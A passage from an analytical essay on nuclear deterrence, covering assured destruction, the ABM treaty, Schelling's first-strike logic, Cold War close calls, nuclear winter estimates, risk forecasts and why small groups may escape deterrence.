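McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, needed a way to decide when these forces were large enough. In 1962 he said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim first at the enemy's forces and try to spare cities. This gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more missiles whenever the Soviet Union built more, and he came to rely on another measure, which he called assured destruction. He defined it as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, or combination of aggressors, even after absorbing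 a surprise first strike.

He lowered his threshold for "unacceptable" damage over time. In 1965 he told Congress that destroying a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. By 1968 he had reduced this to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. In the 1967 speech he said that 400 of the 2,200 weapons on alert could destroy over a third of the population and half of industry.

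The figures came from calculations by civilian analysts in the Pentagon. Two of them, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, published a version in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), expressed in one-megaton warheads that reach their targets:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

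Soviet industry was concentrated in a limited number of cities, so the first few hundred warheads would do most of the damage. Going from 400 to 800 would raise the share of the population killed by nine percentage points and the share of industry destroyed by only one. McNamara set his standard roughly where additional warheads stopped making much difference. He could then refuse requests for more by arguing that they would add almost no deterrence, and he held the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles although Air Force leaders had wanted several thousand.

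The table shows what American weapons could do, but it doesn't show what Soviet leaders feared. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, McNamara's standard was many times higher than deterrence required. It was probably meant to persuade Congress and the generals as much as Moscow.

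McNamara's limit was also loose. The weapons on alert already numbered more than five times the 400 that he said would suffice, because he insisted on planning for the worst plausible case. He had limited launchers but not warheads, and in 1970 the United States began fitting several warheads to each missile. The standard also did not describe how the country would have fought. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a synopsis of McNamara's views by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, records that he also wanted forces to limit the damage to the United States and its allies if deterrence failed.

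### MAD and the treaty against defences

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had a large force of missiles in silos and a growing fleet of missile submarines, so destruction was now assured on both sides. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, wanted the United States to defend its cities against missiles. He added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase and pointed out that the initials spelled MAD. He thought it perverse for a government to leave its own people exposed on purpose.

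The case against missile defences is that they reduce *p*, the chance of effective retaliation in the condition above, just as destroying the other side's missiles on the ground does. An imperfect shield might be useless against a thousand missiles but able to stop the twenty that remained after a surprise attack, so a government that saw its rival building one could reasonably fear that the rival was preparing to strike first.

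McNamara argued in a 1967 speech that a heavy American missile defence would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to increase its offensive forces until they cancelled the American advantage (quoted in U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). Both countries would then have spent a fortune without gaining an advantage. He had already made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin, who considered defence moral and attack immoral, as "bemused".

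Mistaken beliefs about the other side's defences could have the same effect as real defences. The U.S. State Department's history of the period describes the Tallinn system, an ambiguous Soviet installation that the Joint Chiefs cited as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to build American defences. Further intelligence showed that the Soviet system was weak and posed no major threat to America's ability to retaliate.

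McNamara nevertheless used the 1967 speech to announce a small missile defence, which he justified mainly by the threat from China. But Soviet leaders came to share his view of large defences. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. They reduced the limit to one site in 1974. Neither government could then hope to survive a nuclear war by shooting down the other's missiles.

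Brennan's objection still has force. Mutual vulnerability under the treaty made a deliberate attack less attractive, but it left both populations defenceless if somebody launched by mistake or didn't care about the consequences.

### Caution, taboo or weariness of war

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, made a confident case for nuclear deterrence in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that governments often start conventional wars because they misjudge who will win. Before 1914, a general could study railway timetables, count divisions and persuade himself that his side would be in the enemy's capital within weeks. The possible losses in a nuclear war, by contrast, are so large and obvious that even a foolish government can understand them.

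Waltz thought that this applied to hostile and brutal governments as well. A ruler who murders his own citizens usually does so to stay in power, and provoking a nuclear state could threaten that power. China under Mao, for example, went through the violence of the Cultural Revolution soon after it acquired nuclear weapons, yet it never used them, and it kept its border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969 from becoming a general war. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and India ordered its air force not to cross the line that divides the region.

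These cases also show the limits of the argument, because nuclear states fought each other in both. States without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear states too. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel probably had nuclear weapons, and Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Waltz's defenders can answer that the attackers had limited aims and none threatened to conquer the nuclear state. Scott Sagan, Waltz's best-known critic, argued that military organizations are prone to accidents and have their own interests, so they may not behave as a rational state would.

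Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain restraint towards countries that could not retaliate. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 but did not use them again after 1945. It later accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition had developed, so that leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as something a civilized country does not do.

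Some of Tannenwald's best evidence for a nuclear taboo comes from officials who disliked it. Dulles complained in 1953 that the United States had to find a way to remove the taboo on nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower said publicly in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them as one would use a bullet. Dulles would have had no reason to complain about a taboo if nobody had felt one. By the 1991 Gulf War, she argues, American leaders hardly considered nuclear use a real option.

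But American leaders had other reasons to hold back in these wars. There were few good targets in the jungle, and they worried that the Soviet Union or China might join in. They also had to consider the precedent they would set for countries that might one day use nuclear weapons against Americans. Public opinion may also be a weaker barrier than the word "taboo" suggests. In a survey experiment that Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most American respondents approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

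The political scientist John Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons did much to prevent another world war. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the Second World War had already made another war between great powers unthinkable to anyone who remembered it. In his view, the victors were fairly content with what they had, and Soviet leaders expected to spread communism through revolutions abroad, not by invading the United States. He compared nuclear and conventional world war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and from a fifth-floor window, since the first is worse but a person reasonably satisfied with life will do neither.

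Brodie had noticed the difficulty with this argument more than forty years earlier. He wrote that people in the 1930s probably felt a deeper and more general revulsion against war than in any earlier era, and the worst war in history followed. Mueller replies that it took Hitler to start it. That is plausible, but it means peace depended on no similar person coming to power, and the threat of nuclear retaliation might have restrained such a person where memories of the last war did not. Mueller is more convincing about the years when everyone was cautious anyway than about the crises in which someone was not. Khrushchev gave the effects of a thermonuclear war as his reason for rejecting Castro's advice in October 1962.

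The three explanations can all be partly true. Fear of retaliation was probably the main restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the taboo mattered more where the enemy had no bomb. The difference matters for the future because these two restraints would fail in different ways. A technical breakthrough that made submarines easy to find would weaken the fear of retaliation without weakening the taboo. The taboo might be badly damaged by a single nuclear attack that brought the attacker some advantage, even if every arsenal remained intact.

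### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

Eighty-one years without nuclear use show that nuclear states are not bound to use their weapons within a few years of acquiring them. They also make a high yearly risk unlikely. If the chance of nuclear use had been a constant 5 per cent a year, the probability of avoiding it for the whole period would have been less than 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been about 44 per cent, so the record is compatible with a risk of that size.

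Historians can't tell from the record which explanation is right. The fear of retaliation, the taboo against using nuclear weapons and the memory of world war were all present in the Cold War, and there is no second Cold War to compare it with, in which bombers were vulnerable or Hiroshima had not been bombed. Historians can study why leaders held back in particular crises, but leaders have reasons to describe themselves afterwards as principled or prudent.

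The decades of nuclear restraint are a poor guide to the future, because for most of that time two governments held nearly all the weapons and had years to learn each other's habits. From 1972 they also negotiated limits on their forces.

### After New START

The last of those limits ended in February 2026, when the New START treaty expired. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed it in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each, and allowed each up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. The two governments had extended the treaty for five years in 2021 but did not replace it when the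 extension ended.

No treaty now limits the size of any of the nine nuclear arsenals. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* gives estimates of more than 5,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia and more than 600 for China. France has nearly 300. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the United Kingdom had about 225, India 180, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50.

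The end of the treaty did not immediately set off an arms race. In February, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, podcast, 2026). Russia also offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow said Washington had still not replied by 20 October, when the Kremlin's spokesman called the situation extremely dangerous (Soha, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, 2026).

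In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would stop disclosing the size of its arsenal, which he planned to enlarge. Soha also cites an NBC report from August that the Pentagon was studying a strategy with a larger role for short-range nuclear weapons. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) reports that in May the two governments said President Trump's planned missile shield threatened strategic stability. McNamara had told Kosygin essentially the same thing about such systems.

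Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits or date. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Trump said beforehand that the three countries were well placed to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons. China, however, has long maintained that the United States and Russia must make large cuts first.

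The same three governments, with Britain and France, had already affirmed the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, in a statement published by the White House (2022). They added that nuclear weapons should "deter aggression, and prevent war". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Leaders can sincerely believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still expect to win a conventional one. They may even be more confident of winning because they think fear of escalation will keep the other side out.

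Mutual deterrence predates New START and has survived its end, because Russia and the United States still have far more survivable weapons than deterrence requires. China's arsenal is growing, but by McNamara's measure the United States does not need as many warheads as Russia and China combined. It needs only enough to be able to retaliate after an attack by both. The loss of inspections may be more serious than the loss of the treaty's limits. Without inspections, each government has to rely on its own intelligence about the other's forces, and planners who assume the worst plausible case may mistake something harmless for a threat, as the Joint Chiefs did with the Tallinn system.

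## How states could cause a catastrophe that none of them wants

A government that prefers peace to any victory may still start a nuclear war if it believes its enemy is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

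Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could fall into the same trap. The version in the 1980 edition of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* compares two mistakes. A government can attack an enemy who would have left it alone, or it can wait for an enemy who was going to attack. Let *P* be the chance that the other side will attack. Let *D* be the damage a government avoids by striking first if the other side was going to attack, and *C* the cost of striking if it wasn't. Striking first is the better choice when

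*P* × *D* > (1 − *P*) × *C*

In Schelling's example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being taken by surprise −0.5. Both sides prefer peace even to winning, and *D* and *C* are both 0.5. A government should strike if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is above 50 per cent. At 20 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the expected loss from striking needlessly is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it should wait. At 60 per cent, the losses are 0.3 and 0.2, so it should strike.

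Governments seldom think an attack is more likely than not, but the probability at which striking first makes sense depends on the weapons. If a state would suffer nine times as much harm from being surprised as from launching a needless attack, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. It is higher when forces can survive a surprise attack, because striking first then prevents little damage and provokes retaliation. If a needless attack would bring a state fifty times the harm that going first would avoid, its government would have to be about 98 per cent sure an attack was coming.

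Schelling had expected the two sides' fears to feed on each other, but they didn't when both governments were calm and knew each other's chances of attacking irrationally. If either chance was high enough, both sides attacked at once; otherwise, both waited. The fears do feed on each other when fear makes mistakes more likely. A warning system may mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and a frightened government will demand less evidence before it responds, which means more false alarms. Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, plus half of whatever chance it sees in the other. Both chances settle at 4 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20 per cent, and if it adds all of it, they keep rising until somebody attacks.

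A government can therefore make itself safer by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise the enemy, or even by paying for the enemy's warning system. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

Bostrom calls the opposite situation a "safe first strike", in which the side that attacks first can expect to escape serious retaliation. He imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect and each explosion could destroy weapons over a much wider area. The fact that only a handful of leaders could start a nuclear war would then offer little protection, even if none of them wanted to destroy the world, because the wish to forestall an enemy's attack is a normal motive and most of them might act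 on it.

### What the war plans would have done

From 1961, the United States combined the nuclear targets of its Air Force, Navy and Army in the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). According to Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the SIOP consistently included an option to strike first at Soviet military targets if intelligence showed that the Soviet Union was preparing to launch.

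In June 1961, with a crisis building over Berlin, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated the effects of an attack by the full U.S. nuclear force. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that they expected it to kill 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, a share given as 54 per cent although it is about half. They also expected about 104 million deaths in China and 2.6 million in Poland. Yet an American pre-emptive attack would have severely damaged only 42 per cent of the Soviet forces able to strike the United States. In July, Kennedy heard a briefing on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack that would have killed 48 to 71 million Americans outright, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). By the U.S. government's own estimates, neither side could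 expect to destroy enough of the other's weapons to be safe.

Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND consultant to the Defense Department, drafted the White House's questions to the Joint Chiefs about how many people a US nuclear attack would kill. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls that the Joint Chiefs predicted 275 million immediate deaths in the Soviet Union and China, rising to 325 million within six months. With deaths in Eastern Europe, and from fallout over Western Europe and neutral neighbours such as Finland and India, the total was roughly 600 million. That was about a fifth of the people then alive, which is more than Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, and it excluded deaths from any Soviet retaliation.

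Ellsberg was recalling documents he had seen decades earlier, and his figures for the Soviet Union and China are well above the Chiefs' June estimate, even without counting the later deaths. But he notes that the planners left out deaths from fire because they found fire harder to predict than blast. He thinks a realistic total would have been a billion or more.

The planners who produced these numbers wanted to be 95 per cent sure of destroying the targets that directly threatened the United States, not to kill as many people as possible. They therefore assigned several weapons to some of those targets. Their criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons on a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed in 1945. The National Security Archive found that Army and Navy leaders worried that the fallout could endanger Americans as well as the enemy, and that the commandant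 of the Marine Corps objected to a single target list that didn't separate communist countries at war with the United States from those at peace.

Soviet leaders had similar fears. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the Pentagon, drew on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, nearly all of whom had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. They based this belief partly on the design of American missile silos, which seemed too weakly protected to be meant for retaliation. Soviet leaders kept the option of striking first if they saw an attack coming, and Brezhnev did not renounce it until 1980. Each government's precautions gave the other a reason to take its own, which is close to Schelling's spiral.

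These officials had an interest in presenting their plans as defensive. But Burr and Savranskaya also describe a general's memory that suggests Soviet leaders were not eager for war. He recalled a 1972 exercise at which leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When officers asked Brezhnev to press a button, he trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

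### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

If deterrence depends on retaliation being certain, a government might consider taking the decision away from people, who could hesitate. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which *Air Force Magazine* excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a $10 billion device, buried deep underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

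Kahn thought the machine was, on paper, nearly an ideal deterrent against direct attack. He rejected it because any deterrent might fail, and this one would then kill everybody, with no chance for a person to intervene. He also thought the Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and that each side would probably put building such a machine first on the list of acts it forbade the other. He was surprised by how unanimously people found the idea unacceptable, and he expected most decision-makers to prefer surrender or a large risk of surprise attack to building one.

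The Soviet Union nevertheless worked on automatic retaliation, though not on a device to kill everyone. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet leaders feared American missiles could kill them within minutes. Their response was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. If commanders could no longer send orders in the usual way, special rockets would take off from heavily protected silos and transmit launch codes to the surviving missiles.

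How automatic the system was remains uncertain. In 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines and colleagues that light, radioactivity and overpressure together would trigger the rockets, and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button." He added that the system was off and that the authorities would activate it only in a crisis. But General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored an automatic trigger and stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, said that a crew in a deep bunker would make the final decision. The command rockets certainly existed. Viktor Yesin, a retired commander, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it (Russian Defense Policy translates his remarks). There is no good evidence that the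 system has ever been able to start a war by itself in peacetime.

Perimeter may even have made war less likely. A leader who expects to die before he can retaliate has a strong reason to launch as soon as his radars report an attack, and a system that guarantees retaliation lets him wait. This works even if the enemy doesn't know about the system. But sensors or software, including any AI that governments might add, could be wrong when nobody is left to check them.

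### Four close calls

On 27 October 1962, the day before Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* gives the account of Vadim Orlov, an officer on board. The temperature reached 120°F (49°C), and some sailors lost consciousness as the oxygen ran low. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, told him the rules allowed firing only if the hull had ruptured. Savitsky cancelled the order and surfaced.

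Arkhipov told the story differently at a conference in Moscow in 1997. In his version, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when low-flying American aircraft fired alongside it and blinded the men on the bridge with lights. Savitsky might have taken this for an attack, dived and fired. The National Security Archive regards Arkhipov's account as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo that night. The two accounts agree that Savitsky was under extreme strain and had a nuclear weapon, but they differ on what alarmed him and how close he came to using it.

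According to History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger*, many nuclear historians regard that Saturday as the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Firing the torpedo wouldn't have made nuclear war certain, since Kennedy could still have chosen a limited response. Kennedy later put the chance of the whole crisis ending in war at between one in three and even, while Bundy put it at no more than about one in a hundred. Both made their estimates before Americans knew that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describe the Navy forcing another Soviet submarine to the surface a few days later, again without knowing that it carried one.

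On 9 November 1979, American warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders decided not to retaliate. The Union says a technician had put a training tape into an operational computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* instead describes the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system.

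New procedures stopped training tapes from running on the main system, but more false warnings followed in May and June 1980. Investigators traced the June alarms to a faulty computer chip. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". In another false alarm, a warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, told the national security adviser that the alarm had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

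These alarms were probably less close to causing a war than B-59 was. Officers could check the computers' warnings against satellite and radar data, and each time they found no sign of an attack. But the alarms came in peacetime, and officers might have judged them differently in October 1962.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he had distrusted the new system and that ground radars had shown nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the error.

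Korobushin's testimony suggests that Petrov's popular title, "the man who saved the world", may be too strong. He told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet command did not treat a satellite warning as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Radar would not have confirmed the false warning that Petrov received. But Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems and had a reason to defend them. He also recalled great fear of an American first strike, and Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, said that his department considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and organized night shifts.

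Six weeks later NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) presents documents showing that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use the exercise as cover for a real attack. The Archive's researchers concluded that the world came "frighteningly close" to nuclear war that year, according to History News Network's *1983*. But the historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders understood they were watching an exercise and never seriously expected an attack. The documents are good evidence of general anxiety but much weaker evidence that anybody was about to order a launch.

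The last of the four happened after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the operators. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

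It seems implausible that this was the most dangerous moment of the missile age, as Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, believed. Relations with the United States were fairly good, and a single missile would have been a strange way to begin a war. Sceptics also point out that Yeltsin had a political reason to look in command, since his war in Chechnya was going badly. But the episode does show that advance notice can fail simply because a message isn't delivered.

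### Sagan and Waltz on accidents

Scott Sagan thinks such incidents are a predictable result of how organizations work. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and where a failure in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Nuclear forces on alert have both of these features.

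Sagan found that safety measures could create danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm rang the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

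In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force flew bombers there to watch the radar, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a breakdown if the station went silent. If a bomb had gone off and destroyed the station, the accident would have looked like a Soviet attack, which is the kind of confusion the flights were meant to prevent.

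The rules on who could order a launch had a similar drawback. Ellsberg reports that Eisenhower had secretly allowed regional commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington in a crisis, so that an attack on the capital would not prevent retaliation. The commander in the Pacific had passed that authority to officers below him, even though his communications with Washington failed about once a day.

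Waltz replied that none of these accidents had led to nuclear war. He thought the safeguards worked because the people involved knew how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. He added that new nuclear states have few weapons and strong reasons to guard them, so they may find them easier to control than the superpowers did.

The history fits both arguments, because in every near miss one safeguard failed and another held. The risk depends on whether the safeguards can fail together. If a false alarm must pass three independent checks, each of which misses it one time in ten, one alarm in a thousand will get through, and twenty alarms carry a total risk of about 2 per cent. But in a crisis, the same fear may weaken every check. If each then misses half the time, one alarm in eight gets through. Sagan's argument is therefore stronger than Waltz's when applied to the future, because most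 of the false alarms happened in calm periods and are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform in a serious crisis.

Better equipment can't remove all the danger either, because governments sometimes create risk deliberately. A government can't credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy its own country to defend a small one. But Schelling pointed out that it can move troops into a position where fighting may get out of control whatever it decides. The enemy has to take that threat seriously only because the risk of losing control is real.

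### Nuclear winter

Even a completely successful first strike might endanger the attacker. Nuclear explosions over cities would start large fires that would send up black smoke. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain for years. Sunlight heats the soot, making it rise higher, and winds spread it around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail far from the war.

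Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in the journal *Nature Food*, combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would go hungry. Four of their six scenarios give an idea of the range:

| Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
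| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In each case famine would kill many times more people than the explosions. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat some of the crops they now feed to animals. Better rationing or emergency foods could reduce the deaths, while looting and the collapse of governments could increase them.

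The main dispute is about how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate for long. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated a fire after a nuclear explosion and found that most of the smoke stayed too low to do so. Alan Robock and colleagues, including some of Xia's co-authors, replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that a dense city would produce a much stronger fire. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the result depends heavily on how much fuel burns.

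Real fires provide mixed evidence for nuclear winter. When Iraqi troops set Kuwait's oil wells alight in 1991, the smoke stayed low and did not cause the widespread cooling that some scientists had predicted. But in 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it further, as nuclear winter models predict. This supports the mechanism in the models but not the size of the effect, because the amount of smoke was a small fraction of what they assume for a war.

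The US National Academies have twice examined how nuclear war would affect the environment. In 1985 they found "a clear possibility" that a major nuclear war would severely affect much of the northern temperate zone, but declined to give a firm forecast. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) they again found large uncertainties, from what would burn to how ecosystems and food supplies would respond, and recommended that research groups test their models against each other. This uncertainty is little reassurance to a government planning a large attack, because the possible outcomes include severe ones as well as mild ones.

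If nuclear winter is real, a large attack on cities would destroy the attacker too, even if no enemy missiles survived. In Xia's worst case, most people in both the United States and Russia would starve. In Schelling's condition, the harm from a needless attack, *C*, goes up enormously, while the damage avoided by going first, *D*, goes down, because smoke from the attacker's own weapons would bring famine anyway. Even a leader who is unsure of the theory has a strong reason not to attack if he sees a one-in-three chance of starving his own country.

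But a strike limited to missile silos on open plains would burn much less than one on cities, so a government might hope to avoid the worst. Leaders also have to know about the danger to be deterred by it. American planners in 1961 did not know. Ellsberg, quoted by WTTW, believes their plans would have starved nearly all of the three billion people then alive, though this estimate depends on the more severe soot models. Soviet analysts discussed the climatic effects in the 1970s. Burr and Savranskaya report that in the early 1980s Castro again raised the possibility of nuclear strikes on the United States, and stopped only when Soviet officials explained what the strikes would do to Cuba's environment.

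### How likely is nuclear war?

Nobody can calculate the probability of nuclear war from its frequency, so estimates of it are judgements. For its 2024 report on nuclear risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent.

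If the yearly risk stayed constant, which is doubtful, the experts' figure would equal a risk of about 0.24 per cent a year, or about 22 per cent over a century. The superforecasters' figure would equal about 0.05 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over a century.

Forecasters thought worse outcomes were less likely. In a tournament that the institute held in 2022, experts gave an 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or at least 800 million people, by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4 per cent. Experts gave about a 0.5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by then, and superforecasters gave about 0.07 per cent.

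Experts have also given much higher figures. Senator Richard Lugar surveyed specialists in 2005, and their average estimate was a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack happened, but that doesn't prove them wrong, since they thought an attack was less likely than not. Even if they were right about the yearly risk, the chance of no attack in the 21 years to 2026 would have been 49 per cent. The superforecasters' general record is a reason to give their lower numbers some weight, but they built that record on questions that resolved within months or a few years, many of them about events with past cases that could guide a forecast. Both of the institute's surveys also took place before New START expired.

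## Why individuals and small groups may escape these constraints

Governments may blunder into a nuclear war, but self-interest, fear of retaliation and the reluctance of subordinates make a deliberate one less likely. A lone person or a small group may face none of these restraints. If so, the danger grows as more people become able to cause mass destruction, even if governments act carefully.

### What a small group doesn't have to lose

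A government is vulnerable to retaliation because its enemies know where its capital and bases are, and because it needs the land and people around them. A group of twenty people living in rented flats in several countries has no taxpayers or harvests to protect, and it offers no such target, since a missile fired at any member would mostly kill the neighbours.

Some groups hold territory or rely on a host government, which makes them easier to threaten. The Islamic State governed several million people in Iraq and Syria, but its enemies had taken all its territory there by 2019. The United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001 for sheltering al-Qaeda, which gave other governments a reason not to shelter such groups. A group that needs neither territory nor a host escapes this pressure.

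Even certain retaliation won't deter an attacker who doesn't mind dying and cares about nothing else that his enemies could destroy. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, points out that suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots don't usually fit this description, because they die so that their own side will survive. An enemy can still threaten that side, but would have nothing to threaten if the attacker wanted everyone to die, himself included.

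Retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked. Radar can usually show where a missile came from, but an outbreak of disease may look natural at first, and the person who started it may be far away by the time anyone falls ill. Suppose an attacker values success at 100 units and would lose 1,000 if the authorities identified him. The threat of punishment gives him a reason to hold back only if he thinks the chance of being identified is above 10 per cent. A government planning a missile attack can't expect the chance to be that low, but a careful individual planning to start an outbreak might.

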